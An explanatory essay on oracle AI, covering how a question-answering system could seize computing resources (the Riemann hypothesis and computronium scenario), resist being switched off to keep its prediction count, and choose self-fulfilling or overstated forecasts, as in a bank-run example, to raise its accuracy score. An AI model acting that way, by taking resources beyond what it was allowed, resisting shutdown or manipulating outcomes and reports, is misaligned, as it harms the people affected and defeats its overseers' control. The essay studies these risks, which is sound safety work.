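# Whether an Oracle AI Can Compute Its Answers Without Harmful Side Effects

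## What an oracle AI is and how answering can affect the world

An oracle AI is a proposed artificial intelligence system that only answers questions. Its designers intend its answers to be its only effect on the world, so it drives no vehicles, places no orders and moves no money. The proposal comes from the literature on superintelligence, meaning possible future systems that outdo humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers in that literature worry that a system far more capable than its makers could do enormous damage while pursuing a goal they had specified badly. An oracle looks like a way to use that intelligence safely, because it takes no actions that could do such damage.

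But answering is itself an activity that takes hardware, electricity, data and time, and a machine with more of these can usually find a better answer. If it is built to give the best answer it can, seizing more hardware may help it do so, and so may rearranging whatever the question is about. In the extreme case, it could turn the whole planet into a computer to answer a single question. Researchers have proposed several designs to prevent this, which differ in what effects they stop and what they assume.

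### Origin and rationale

The name "oracle AI" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate. The idea was in circulation by 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of superintelligence, argued against it in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He added in the comments that Bostrom was interested in the concept and returned to it every year or so to ask how much safety it would provide. The first long analysis was *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom at the University of Oxford. *Thinking inside the box* defines an oracle AI as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and concludes that such a system might in general be safer than an unrestricted one but remains potentially dangerous.

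Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarised in Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014), compares oracles with genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own, possibly over long periods. A ministry of agriculture might ask an oracle how large next year's wheat harvest will be, order a genie to make it larger, or hand the farms over to a sovereign. Bostrom gives the pocket calculator as an example of a narrow oracle that already has superhuman ability. He also thinks that each type could more or less imitate the others, so the choice between them is about how to control a powerful system and does not limit what the system could eventually do.

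In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the joint paper, Armstrong gives two reasons to prefer an oracle to an AI that acts by itself. First, a system that can only exchange text with its makers has far fewer ways of escaping them than one with access to factories or robot arms. He counts this as a real gain, though an imperfect one because the oracle could still talk people into things. Second, an oracle's designers have less to specify. Libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists would each want to build different values into an autonomous AI, but Armstrong argues that they would all describe the same safe oracle, a machine that stays where it is and answers accurately. Because a whole political and moral outlook takes so long to describe, he estimates that a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe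 oracle, though he doesn't want readers to take the estimate too literally.

He seems right that a machine can estimate a harvest without a theory of the good society. But he assumes that "stay where you are and answer accurately" is itself a short and clear instruction, which Yudkowsky had already disputed in *Dreams of Friendliness*. The instruction has to specify what counts as answering and what counts as doing something else, and these are not categories in physics.

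### Terms

A system's objective is the quantity its makers build or train it to maximize. For an oracle, the natural objective is an accuracy score, which measures how close an answer or a stated probability came to the truth. For example, if an oracle forecasts a harvest of 30 million tonnes and the actual harvest is 28 million, its score might be minus 2, where zero is the best possible score.

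An instrumental goal is something a system pursues only because it helps achieve the system's objective. For example, a student might want a library card only because it will help them pass an exam. For a computing system, the obvious instrumental goal is more computing power.

A side effect is any change in the world, other than the delivered answer, that producing the answer causes. For example, baking bread has the side effect of warming the kitchen. The definition deliberately excludes whatever people do after reading the answer. Armstrong regards persuasion as an oracle's most dangerous tool, and an oracle that explained how to build a weapon would also be dangerous, but in both cases the harm comes from how people use the answer. Side effects could do great harm even when the answer itself, such as "30 million tonnes", is harmless.

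Containment means keeping a system on isolated hardware so that it can affect the outside world only through its answers. The older literature mostly calls this boxing.

### Three routes from a question to the world

In the earlier example, the ministry asks how many tonnes of wheat the country will harvest next year. Producing the answer can change the world in three ways.

The first is getting more resources to compute with. A harvest forecast depends on a weather forecast, and a finer simulation of the weather needs more machines. The oracle might start with the server the ministry gave it. If it can reach a network, it might then rent capacity, break into other people's computers, and eventually have new ones built. The limit of this process is computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. According to LessWrong's entry, more computing power and resources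 help a system whose goal is to hold correct beliefs, so an oracle could conclude that it would answer a certain question more accurately and easily if it turned all the matter outside its box into computronium, which would kill everything alive. The best-known version of this scenario involves a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, instead of a forecast.

The process would not stop at a sensible point if the system's objective counted only accuracy, because even a tiny improvement would raise its score. In an invented example, the expected error is 3 million tonnes on the ministry's own server, 2 million on all the ministry's computers together, 1.5 million on every data centre in the country, and 1.4 million on a computer the size of a province. Any human forecaster would decline the last step, because people care about the province as well as the forecast.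 The system would take it, because its objective gives the province no weight and the error is slightly smaller. This scenario requires an objective that counts only accuracy, gains from extra computing that shrink without reaching zero, and a system that can act outside its box and picks its actions by their effect on the score. It can happen without malice or any interest in power for its own sake.

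The second route is to change or test the world so that the answer is easier to find, check or get right. The oracle could improve its forecast by covering the fields with sensors, or by ploughing up part of the crop to inspect the roots. It could arrange for all the grain to pass through a single weighing station, so that nobody could dispute the final count. It could also burn the crop and forecast zero, which would give it a perfect score. Burning the crop would take far less power than converting a province into computers, so a cap on computing hardware would not by itself remove the danger.

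*Dreams of Friendliness* gives a more exotic example, in which designers carelessly reward an oracle for answering users' questions quickly and with few resources. The best outcome by that measure is a universe packed with tiny users who ask tiny questions. This oracle would change who is asking rather than change the wheat. A commenter under the same post described an oracle whose objective is the number of correct predictions it has made to date. Switching it off would end the count, so preventing the switch-off becomes an instrumental goal, whatever the current question is. An oracle scored only on one harvest has less reason to care about its own future. The second route therefore depends as much on how far into the future an objective reaches as on what it measures.

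The third route is the direct physical effect of running the machine. Computers draw current and give off heat. Yudkowsky pointed out that even the spinning of a hard drive pulls on objects outside the room and shifts them by something like the width of a neutron, and that chaotic systems magnify small disturbances. The weather is such a system. Over a growing season the motion of the drive could in principle help decide whether a storm hits the wheat. (One reader answered with an old programmers' legend about a much larger drive that walked across the floor and jammed the computer room's only door, so that the staff had to cut a hole in the wall.)

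Nothing directs effects of this kind towards harm. A disturbance too small to notice is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, and ordinary engineering deals with the heat and the electricity bill. The third route matters mainly because it means no physical machine can obey an obvious safety rule, which is that the oracle must not affect the world except through its answers. Yudkowsky had heard people propose enforcing this rule with an infinite penalty. He replied that every available action, including doing nothing, would then carry the same infinite penalty, leaving the system's behaviour undefined. Designers who want to limit side effects have to specify which ones count and how much.

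### Choosing actions and running a procedure

Burning the crop and seizing data centres, unlike giving off waste heat, require a system that selects its actions for their effect on its score. A score-seeking system estimates $E[S \mid a]$, the expected value of its accuracy score $S$, for each available action $a$, and takes the action for which this value is largest. This is fairly harmless if the only possible actions are printing different numbers. If they include making network connections or sending requests to contractors, the system will compare those by expected score too.

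A fixed procedure, by contrast, takes the question and the data, applies a set of steps, prints the result and stops. For example, a simple harvest formula multiplies the planted area by the average yield and corrects for rainfall. If the rainfall figures are poor, the forecast is poor, and the program does not compare ways of getting better figures. Its developers may well have used an accuracy score to tune the formula on past harvests, but the finished formula does not use the score. The word "objective" is therefore ambiguous, since it can describe how people produced a system without describing how the system operates.

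In an early comment exchange on *Dreams of Friendliness*, a commenter named Shane proposed an oracle that only takes in data and combines it into one enormous probability distribution, which people then inspect. He compared it to a file-compression program on an absurdly large computer, which would update and halt without trying to obtain more resources. He thought the danger lay with the users, who might notice that a small modification to let the machine collect its own data would improve its predictions. Another commenter, Vladimir, replied that forming accurate beliefs is a goal like any other and brings the usual subgoal of acquiring resources. He was then pressed on why some AI systems would try to compute outside the box when an ordinary program that finds hard answers is harmless. He offered what he called a semitechnical guess, that the difference might appear when a system models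 the world well enough to represent its own hardware and surroundings as parts of one computation. Shane found this plausible and conceded that the line between the two kinds of system might be very thin.

Heavy searching alone does not make a program dangerous. A participant in *Superintelligence 16*, a later session of Grace's reading group, mentioned constraint solvers, general-purpose programs that search vast numbers of combinations for one that satisfies a list of conditions. He was fairly sure that no agent would emerge from running one. A constraint solver searches only over candidate solutions, whereas a score-seeking oracle with access to the outside would search over possible actions, of which printing an answer is only one.

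Much of the dispute about oracle AI is over what kind of system a capable oracle would be. Bostrom allows that it could be either a tool that is not an agent or an agent whose makers restrict it to answering questions. Yudkowsky holds that a capable oracle needs goals, if only to decide how to think. If the oracle follows a fixed procedure, the ministry has to worry about the power supply and about what officials do with the forecast. If the oracle seeks a high score, the ministry also has to make sure that the best available way to forecast the harvest never involves changing the fields.

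## The machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length study of how to design AI systems that benefit people, contains the best-known story about a system that acquires resources to answer a question. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on the spacing of the prime numbers. As a step towards the solution, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium (matter arranged to compute), and humanity dies out in the process.

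All the damage in this scenario comes from the machine's search for a proof. The question is harmless, and so is the proof, which is a text for mathematicians to read. The scenario therefore separates the side effects of computing an answer from an oracle's other dangers, such as persuasion.

### Where the scenario came from

The scenario seems to have been a stock objection by 2001. Yudkowsky, who didn't claim to have invented it, introduced it as a version of one of the failures people asked him about most often. Earlier in the same study, he mentioned sceptics who raised it against any one-paragraph definition of good behaviour for an AI.

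LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short encyclopedia entry, tentatively credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, but cites no source. Drexler (2015) offers better evidence in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, where he recalls a conversation from about 1990 with Minsky, then chair of his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might similarly adopt the subgoal of turning everything in the universe into computers.

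Minsky probably had the idea about a decade before Yudkowsky wrote it down. But the evidence is one man's memory of a conversation 25 years earlier, and the machine Minsky described was playing chess. Some later reference works credit him with a version about a mathematical problem, which may be a separate remark or the same one retold. It is unclear who first applied the idea to the Riemann hypothesis.

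Bostrom retold the story in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, where the machine uses up even the atoms of the people who once cared about the answer. He called the general pattern infrastructure profusion, in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal and so prevents most of what people value from ever happening. He distinguishes it from perverse instantiation, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its makers didn't intend. The Riemann machine delivers exactly what its makers wanted, whereas a machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into a constant grin.

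Bostrom's other example is an AI that manages a paperclip factory and converts the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. The harm could come from the factories or from the number of paperclips. The Riemann case is the closer model for an oracle because one proof takes up no room, so the harm can only come from the equipment used to find it.

### The argument in four premises

The story rests on an argument that has four premises:

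1. The system's objective rewards a correct answer.
2. More computing raises the chance that the answer is correct.
3. Resources carry no cost in the objective.
4. The system can plan how to acquire more resources, and can carry the plan out.

If all four hold, a system that picks its actions by expected score will acquire every resource it can reach. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and let $p(r)$ be the probability of a correct answer when the system computes with resources $r$. The expected score is then $p(r)$, because the objective subtracts nothing for $r$. As long as $p$ keeps rising with $r$, the best choice is the largest $r$ available. Yudkowsky made this point in 2001, writing that the gain from converting the whole solar system may be extremely small, but conversion is still the better option if the goal gives no weight to the way things are now.

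*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, reduces the argument to one conditional about chess: if the goal is to play well, and more resources help, then the system should get more resources. Omohundro recalls people at his lectures standing up, red in the face, and shouting that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that the argument was anthropomorphic or applied only to evolved systems.

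The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a calmer version of that complaint, which Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 session of her reading group. He thinks that people who fear AI are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto machines, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is right about the second point, and Bostrom agrees with him. But the four premises don't require the system to want to dominate anyone, only to have a goal that more computing serves.

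The argument assumes that the system is rewarded for correct answers. It doesn't apply to a fixed procedure that runs through its steps and stops, because such a procedure has no objective while it runs. A system might also have a different objective, such as the approval of the mathematician who reads the proof. It would then have less use for extra computers, but it might score best by producing a convincing false proof.

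More computing doesn't help with every question. No computer can predict fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time on average. A system working on a question that depends mostly on data would soon run out of uses for processors and have reason to build sensors instead. But a search for a mathematical proof can keep using more processors. A program can list every possible proof in order of length and check each one, and because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, a slightly longer proof can take many times the hardware. This is why Fox, in *Computronium*, an encyclopedia entry on the research site Alignment Forum, says that a purely mathematical goal illustrates the problem most directly.

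Fox also adds a condition, which amounts to the premise about cost, that computronium is worth making only if the matter, time and effort wouldn't serve the goal better in some other way. A system that also had the goal of keeping people alive would lose a great deal by converting them into processors. Designers could instead penalize or cap computing, but the penalty has to appear in the objective. An electricity bill sent to the university's accounts office won't affect the system's choices unless it changes the system's score.

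Finally, a system may be unable to acquire resources, as a pocket calculator is. Bostrom grants that an agent without easy ways of gathering and using resources may find the effort not worth making, and that rivals of similar power may have already taken them. Containment also relies on the system being unable to acquire resources. But removing that ability doesn't change the system's objective, and the system would still score higher with the resources than without them. If it later becomes more capable, or if someone connects it to a network, the argument applies in full even though its goal is the same.

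### An example in which energy is free

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oracle has to say whether a mathematical conjecture is true. If it spends 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) on the question, roughly what an American household uses in a month, it has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each tenfold rise in energy halves that chance. With energy $E$ in megawatt-hours, the chance of error is

$$e(E) = 0.1 \times 2^{-\log_{10} E}.$$

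Three tenfold rises bring the error down to 1.25% and the energy up to 1,000 MWh. After ten, the error is about 0.01%, and the oracle has used 10 billion MWh, or 10,000 terawatt-hours (TWh). The world generates a little over 30,000 TWh of electricity a year, so one answer would take roughly a third of that annual output.

Anyone paying for the power would stop long before that. The first tenfold increase uses 9 MWh and removes five percentage points of error, while the tenth uses 9,000 TWh and removes about a hundredth of a point. Each increase takes ten times as much energy as the previous one and removes half as much error, so the energy needed per point of error removed grows twentyfold each time.

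The oracle's score doesn't include any of this. The tenth rise increases its expected score from about 0.9998 to about 0.9999, so the oracle chooses it. An eleventh would take more than three years of the world's electricity and would increase the score again. Since that much power isn't for sale, the highest-scoring plan would include building power stations.

Real returns to computing might look nothing like this curve, but the conclusion depends only on the error continuing to fall, at whatever rate. If the error stopped falling at 1%, say because the remaining uncertainty came from missing data, the oracle would have no reason to take more energy.

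### Why a finished proof doesn't stop the machine

A proof looks like a natural stopping point. In 2001, Yudkowsky discussed such cases as "once-off goals," which no later event can undo once a system has fulfilled them. The system's continued existence then does nothing for the goal, and all its options have zero value. He guessed that the system would stop acting, lock on to a leftover subgoal, or act at random.

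Bostrom replies that the system can never be completely sure it has fulfilled the goal. He imagines an AI that has to make at least a million paperclips. After its factory has made them, the AI still has a reason to continue rather than halt. Whether a million paperclips exist is a question of fact, and a reasonable system never assigns exactly zero probability to being wrong about a fact. Making more paperclips reduces the chance that it has fallen short.

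Changing the goal to exactly a million paperclips doesn't help much. The AI would stop making paperclips, but it could count them repeatedly and inspect each one for defects. Its memories of making them might be false. It could build any amount of computronium to think more clearly about what it might have overlooked. A goal of between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips fails in the same way, because the AI can't be certain that the number is in that range.

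The Riemann machine could recheck every line of its proof, then the program that did the checking, then the hardware, in case a fault had flipped a bit. Suppose its doubt is $\varepsilon$ when it first finds the proof, and each recheck halves that doubt. After $n$ rechecks the doubt is $\varepsilon/2^n$, and the next recheck reduces it by $\varepsilon/2^{n+1}$. This reduction is never zero, so if rechecking has no downside, the machine always does better to recheck than to stop.

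If an oracle gets one chance to print its answer, and nothing it does afterwards counts, it should put off printing for as long as it can, since a later answer is more likely to be right. Its makers then never get their proof. If it may correct an earlier answer, it can print at once and carry on checking. It takes over more hardware in either case.

The argument is weaker than the one about the original search because it relies on very small numbers. Seizing another data centre carries some risk, perhaps that people notice and switch the machine off before it prints anything. When the doubt is one in a billion billion, even a very small risk outweighs the gain. Ordinary computer arithmetic also keeps only about sixteen significant digits. A program that stored its confidence in the usual way, starting from 90%, would round it up to exactly 1 after about fifty halvings of the doubt. Stopping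 would then score the same as checking, and Yudkowsky's guesses about a system with nothing left to gain would apply. Nobody should rely on a rounding error for safety, though, and a program that stored the doubt instead of the confidence wouldn't make this one.

Commenters on LessWrong discussed an extreme case, asking an oracle for the sum of 1+1. One thought this could hardly be dangerous, because it would be incredibly stupid to build something that takes over the universe to make sure of the answer. Another asked what would happen if the question led the oracle to spend as many resources as possible looking for an inconsistency in the Peano axioms, the standard rules for the arithmetic of whole numbers. If these axioms contradicted one another, they would prove every statement, including that 1+1 is 3, so an oracle seeking complete certainty would have some reason to look. It would also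 have trouble finishing, because the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that axioms of this kind, if they are consistent, can't prove their own consistency.

The first commenter replied that no company would sell such a product. If Apple built an oracle, its customers would have other questions to ask, so it couldn't use all its resources on a problem whose answer is already known with high probability. He said a reasonable oracle would give answers within 2 or 3% of the best possible ones, in a reasonable time. Customers would surely want this, but they would want it because they value their time and money, and the oracle's objective has to reflect that in some way. In effect, he rejected the premise that the objective ignores resource use, and assumed that the designers would reject it too.

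Another commenter tried to put the limits into the question. The user would ask for 1+1 along with questions about the oracle's own conduct, such as whether it would use more than a watt, or more than $10^{27}$ atoms (about 47 kilograms of silicon), on any of the questions. The oracle would work on all of them at once and report which it would answer first. If it would answer the question about atoms before the sum, the user would know not to proceed. The commenter then realized that the oracle would still have to interpret the wording. It might, for instance, count the sun's atoms because the sun was the source of its power. He concluded that no question was safe to ask a powerful oracle until someone had verified how it interpreted sentences.

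Accepting an answer that is good enough is called satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. Bostrom considers a system that stops searching as soon as it finds a plan with, for example, a 95% chance of success. He objects that nothing guarantees the plan will be sensible. If the first plan the system evaluates is to convert the galaxy, that plan passes the 95% test and the search ends. This gap is real but may be narrower than he suggests. A system that evaluated plans in order of the energy they used would reach a modest plan first, if any modest plan could pass. Satisficing therefore needs a rule for the order of the search, and a rule that puts low-energy plans first already takes energy use into account.

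### Making the proof part of a wider aim

Yudkowsky himself didn't find the scenario very threatening in 2001. He was designing an AI with broad aims, including the welfare of the people it served. Such an AI would work on the Riemann hypothesis only because somebody asked it to, and killing that person would defeat the purpose. He compared this mistake to putting on one's shoes before one's socks, but on a larger scale.

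An AI of this kind could still destroy the solar system by mistake if it didn't think far enough ahead or know enough to foresee the result. Yudkowsky proposed a check that takes little computing. Before acting, the AI estimates how many grams of matter the action would affect. If the number is large, it devotes much more computing to working out the consequences. He also argued that an AI intelligent enough to convert the solar system would be intelligent enough to notice that this harms people, and that researchers would first see many smaller mistakes of the same sort in the laboratory.

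The check's advantage is simplicity. A system can estimate mass without any theory of ethics, and proving a theorem doesn't ordinarily involve moving a planet. But mass is a poor measure of some kinds of acquisition. An oracle that broke into every data centre in a country would move almost no matter, so it might never trigger the check. Designers would need further triggers for the use of energy or other people's machines.

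A trigger also only starts a forecast. Suppose the check works, and the AI correctly predicts that its plan will kill everyone and slightly raise the chance of a proof. An AI that cares about people would reject the plan, but one whose only goal is the proof would go ahead, because the deaths don't lower the plan's score. The same objection applies to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would notice the harm. Bostrom answers the general form of this claim by arguing that an AI may fully understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it.

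Yudkowsky called building an AI whose only goal is the proof "sheer gibbering stupidity". He explained that a person's wish for a proof is subordinate to other wishes. There has to be somebody to report the proof to, and nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people for it. Designers who make the proof the AI's ultimate goal leave out these other wishes. He proposed giving the AI the wider goals as well, so that the proof stays a subgoal.

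An oracle with broad and correct aims would be safe from the Riemann catastrophe, but someone would have to specify those aims. On Armstrong's account, part of an oracle's appeal was that nobody would have to do this, so designers could put off building an AI with such aims.

### Whether anyone would build it

Many people reply that no competent engineer would give a powerful machine such a crude objective. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, one reader wrote that a sensibly designed mind wouldn't reduce all its concerns to a single quantity, and told the others to drop the paperclip maximizers. Another said that every real project has a deadline and a budget, and that no one would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimizing. Minsky reportedly found such outcomes hard to take seriously because he expected people to test an AI thoroughly before using it.

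Much of this is right as a description of engineering. But the point about the electricity bill holds only while the machine depends on someone to pay it, and the scenario concerns a machine that can take electricity without its owners' approval.

The crude objective could easily come about by omission, which the reply also overlooks when it treats the objective as a bizarre choice. The ministry's harvest forecaster from the previous section runs on one server, and its developers score it on accuracy alone. They leave energy out of the score because the server draws the same modest current whatever the program does, so a term for energy would change nothing. The omission starts to matter only when a more capable successor can rent or seize other machines, and by then the score may be an old piece of code that everyone trusts. Yudkowsky noticed in 2001 that subtler forms of the single-goal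 mistake were common among people who wanted to control AI systems or to build tools. Scoring an oracle only on accuracy looks like one of those subtler forms.

Grace, in *Superintelligence 12*, contrasts two mistakes a person can make with a satellite navigation device. Someone who wires it wrongly will probably get a dead device, while someone who types in the wrong address will get competent directions to the wrong place. Leaving resources out of an oracle's objective resembles typing in the wrong address, because everything that makes the machine good at finding proofs still works.

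A further reply under *Superintelligence 12* suggests instead telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter argues that if an AI can't understand the part about not disturbing the world, there is no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips". This argument is somewhat persuasive for paperclips, because both parts of the instruction use everyday concepts, but much less so for the Riemann hypothesis. A program that checks whether a formal proof is valid can be a few hundred lines long, but nobody knows how to write a program of any length that checks whether a plan leaves the world undisturbed. Designers can therefore specify the goal of proving the hypothesis exactly, long before they can specify the restriction that would make that goal safe.

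Minsky trusted testing, but a test can show whether a system's objective takes resources into account only if the system has resources within reach to seize. On a sealed server with nothing to seize, the system will look like a well-behaved theorem prover either way. Some tests of AI agents in 2026 left resources within reach by accident.

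## The forecaster whose forecast changes the outcome

*Dreams of Friendliness* describes a system that fills the universe with tiny users so that it faces only easy questions. An oracle scored on accuracy can similarly make the world easier to forecast, for example by burning the wheat crop and forecasting a harvest of zero.

Sometimes announcing the forecast is enough to change the world in this way. In 2019 Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a machine trained only to predict accurately. The people around it come to realize that its predictions may be helping to cause the events they describe. If such a machine predicted a flour shortage, customers might rush to buy flour and cause one. A prediction that comes true because somebody announced it is called self-fulfilling, and social scientists were debating such predictions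 decades before anyone worried about oracle AI.

### Why an accuracy score rewards a predictable world

Suppose an oracle announces the probability $p$ that some event will happen, and let $f(p)$ be the chance of the event once people have heard the announcement. If nobody reacts, $f(p)$ is the same number whatever the oracle announces. If people do react, the oracle needs a forecast that is still right after they have heard it:

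$$p = f(p).$$

A forecast that satisfies this equation is self-consistent. There may be one such forecast, several, or none. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak is certain. Then no forecast is self-consistent, because any forecast above one half leads officials to prevent the outbreak, and any other forecast lets it happen.

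One common accuracy score uses the squared difference between the announced probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected squared error has two parts, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out:

$$(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1 - f(p)).$$

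The part on the left measures how far the announced probability is from the actual probability. The part on the right measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest when the chance is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. A meteorologist's forecast doesn't affect the rain, so the meteorologist can reduce only the left part, by announcing the actual probability. A score is strictly proper if, for events the forecaster can't influence, reporting one's actual belief always gives a better expected score than reporting anything else. But when the announcement affects the event, the forecaster can also reduce the right part, and this improves the expected score as much as an equal reduction in the left part.

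### A bank run with three honest forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of the chance of a run on a certain bank. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses an example of this kind; the numbers here are invented. Readers who see a low forecast leave their money in the bank, so publishing 10% leads to an actual chance of 5%. Readers who see a high forecast start queuing to withdraw their money, so publishing 80% leads to an actual chance of 92%. The forecasts that remain accurate after publication are 2%, 50% and 99%.

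The oracle's score is logarithmic, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever then happened. This score is strictly proper, and with the sign reversed it is the error that developers minimize when they train large language models to predict text. Zero is the best possible score. For a self-consistent forecast $p$, the expected score is $p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
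|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | −0.098 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.693 |
| 99% | 99% | −0.056 |

All three forecasts are honest. An oracle that picks the one with the highest expected score will publish 99%. The bank will then almost certainly face a run, which it would almost certainly have avoided if the newspaper had printed 2%.

The forecast of a run scores higher only because 99% is one percentage point from certainty and 2% is two. If the calm forecast had been 0.5%, its score would have been about −0.031 and the oracle would have published that instead. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, and 10% and 90% get the same logarithmic score. They prove that under any strictly proper score, a self-consistent forecast that lies between others never scores best. The oracle therefore avoids the middle forecast and publishes whichever of the others scores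 higher, regardless of the depositors' welfare.

### Which forecasters would choose the run

Demski imagined a machine trained by something like gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a program's parameters to reduce its error. In the usual form of gradient descent, each step adjusts the program so that its forecast would have been closer to the outcome that occurred. It doesn't account for the possibility that a different forecast would have led to a different outcome, so it doesn't compare the bank's three possible futures.

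Oesterheld and colleagues show that training of this sort can settle on a self-consistent forecast without favoring one over another. In the simplest version, the trainer replaces each forecast with the probability of a run that the forecast produced. A forecast that starts at 30% then falls towards 2%, while one that starts at 60% rises towards 99%. A run can still happen, but only because of where the forecast happened to start. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system would probably be safer than one that maximizes its score. That seems right, although a run would harm depositors just as much in either case.

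John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, answered Demski by describing a predictor that doesn't represent itself as part of the world it models. Its model may include a device called the Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions, but it doesn't identify that device as itself. It therefore has no reason to consider the effects of its own announcements. This protection ends if the predictor works out where the announcements come from.

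Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a predictor might come to choose forecasts for their effects even if nobody trained it to:

- It might learn to search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores.
- Developers or markets might keep whichever of many predictors scores best, and so select the ones that happen to steer events.
- A predictor trained entirely on historical data, which it couldn't affect, might go on pursuing accuracy in a setting where it knows that it has influence.
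- Developers might produce powerful systems by some method other than gradient-based training.

### Publishing a forecast and acting on the world

The oracle needs access only to its answer to choose 99% over 2%. Even on a sealed computer with no network connection, it could cause the bank run if people react to its forecasts, it can predict their reactions, and it selects forecasts by expected score. Strictly speaking, the run isn't a side effect, because the depositors cause it by acting on what they read.

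A forecaster that could act in other ways would have much more influence on the outcome. It could publish 99% and then withdraw large deposits itself, or spread rumours about the bank, until the chance of a run was closer to 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier research on forecasters who manipulate an event after predicting it. Such actions could also lead to the most extreme outcomes, since a system that controlled machinery could do more damage than most newspaper forecasts. Hudson repeats an observation from earlier work that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one. Acting in these ways requires money, accounts or a network connection, which containment is meant to remove.

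The two kinds of influence can also support each other. To find the best-scoring announcement, an oracle has to predict how thousands of readers will react to each candidate, and more computing power improves those predictions. An oracle that could acquire hardware would therefore have a reason to do so even if it influenced people only through its answers. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open how much computing such an oracle would spend on getting better at influencing the world.

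### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

So far the bank's oracle has chosen only among honest forecasts, but a dishonest one can score higher. Suppose that near 99%, each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the actual chance of a run by half a percentage point. If the oracle publishes 99.9%, the actual chance rises to 99.45%. The forecast overstates the danger, but its expected score is about −0.039, compared with −0.056 for the honest 99%. Misstating the chance lowers the score a little, but making the run more certain raises it by more.

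Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, not just the logarithmic one, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores higher. They also consider reactions to the forecast drawn at random from a sufficiently varied range of smooth possibilities. The best-scoring forecast is then self-consistent with probability zero, setting aside forecasts that treat some outcome as impossible.

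How large the misstatement can be depends on how strongly people react. Let $L_f$ be the most that the actual probabilities can change per unit of change in the forecast. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an honest forecast $p$, with $L_G$ its greatest steepness and $\gamma$ a lower limit on how sharply it curves. If $f$ and $G$ are smooth and $\gamma$ is above zero, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

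$$\lVert p - f(p)\rVert \le \frac{L_f L_G}{\gamma}.$$

The bound is small if people react weakly to the forecast, or if the score penalizes misstatements heavily relative to how much it rewards certainty. For a yes-or-no question and the squared-error score, the forecast can be wrong by at most $L_f/2$. If a 10-point change in the forecast moves the actual chance by no more than 2 points, $L_f = 0.2$ and the oracle might misstate the chance by up to 10 percentage points. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 4.5 points.

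When $L_f$ is below 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and the best-scoring forecast differs from it by at most the bound divided by $1 - L_f$. This second bound doesn't apply to the bank, which has three self-consistent forecasts and therefore an $L_f$ of at least 1.

The paper's simulations suggest that large errors would be common. For yes-or-no questions, the bounds were tight when $L_f$ was at most one half. In 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.100, out of a possible 1.41 or so. These were toy models with linear reactions, so they are weak evidence of how newspaper readers behave.

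Designers can do better by choosing a different score, at least for yes-or-no questions. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if designers know an upper limit on $L_f$, some strictly proper score will keep the error as small as they like. But they also show that every score with this guarantee penalizes errors very unevenly, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With $L_f = 1$ and a permitted error of one percentage point, the rule in their proof penalizes a small misstatement near a probability of two thirds about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misstatement near one half. A predictor trained on it might be very poor at recognizing even odds.

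Such a score also still ranks the honest forecasts. Either the highest or the lowest self-consistent probability scores best, which at the bank would be 99% or 2%. Designers could set the score up to favour 2%, but they would have to decide beforehand, for every question, which outcome they preferred. An oracle was attractive partly because it seemed to spare them such decisions.

With three or more possible outcomes, no strictly proper score can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. The error proven unavoidable is modest, roughly $0.013\,L_f$ when influence is weak. For three outcomes, the squared-error score guarantees only an error below about $0.82\,L_f$, so considerably better scores may exist.

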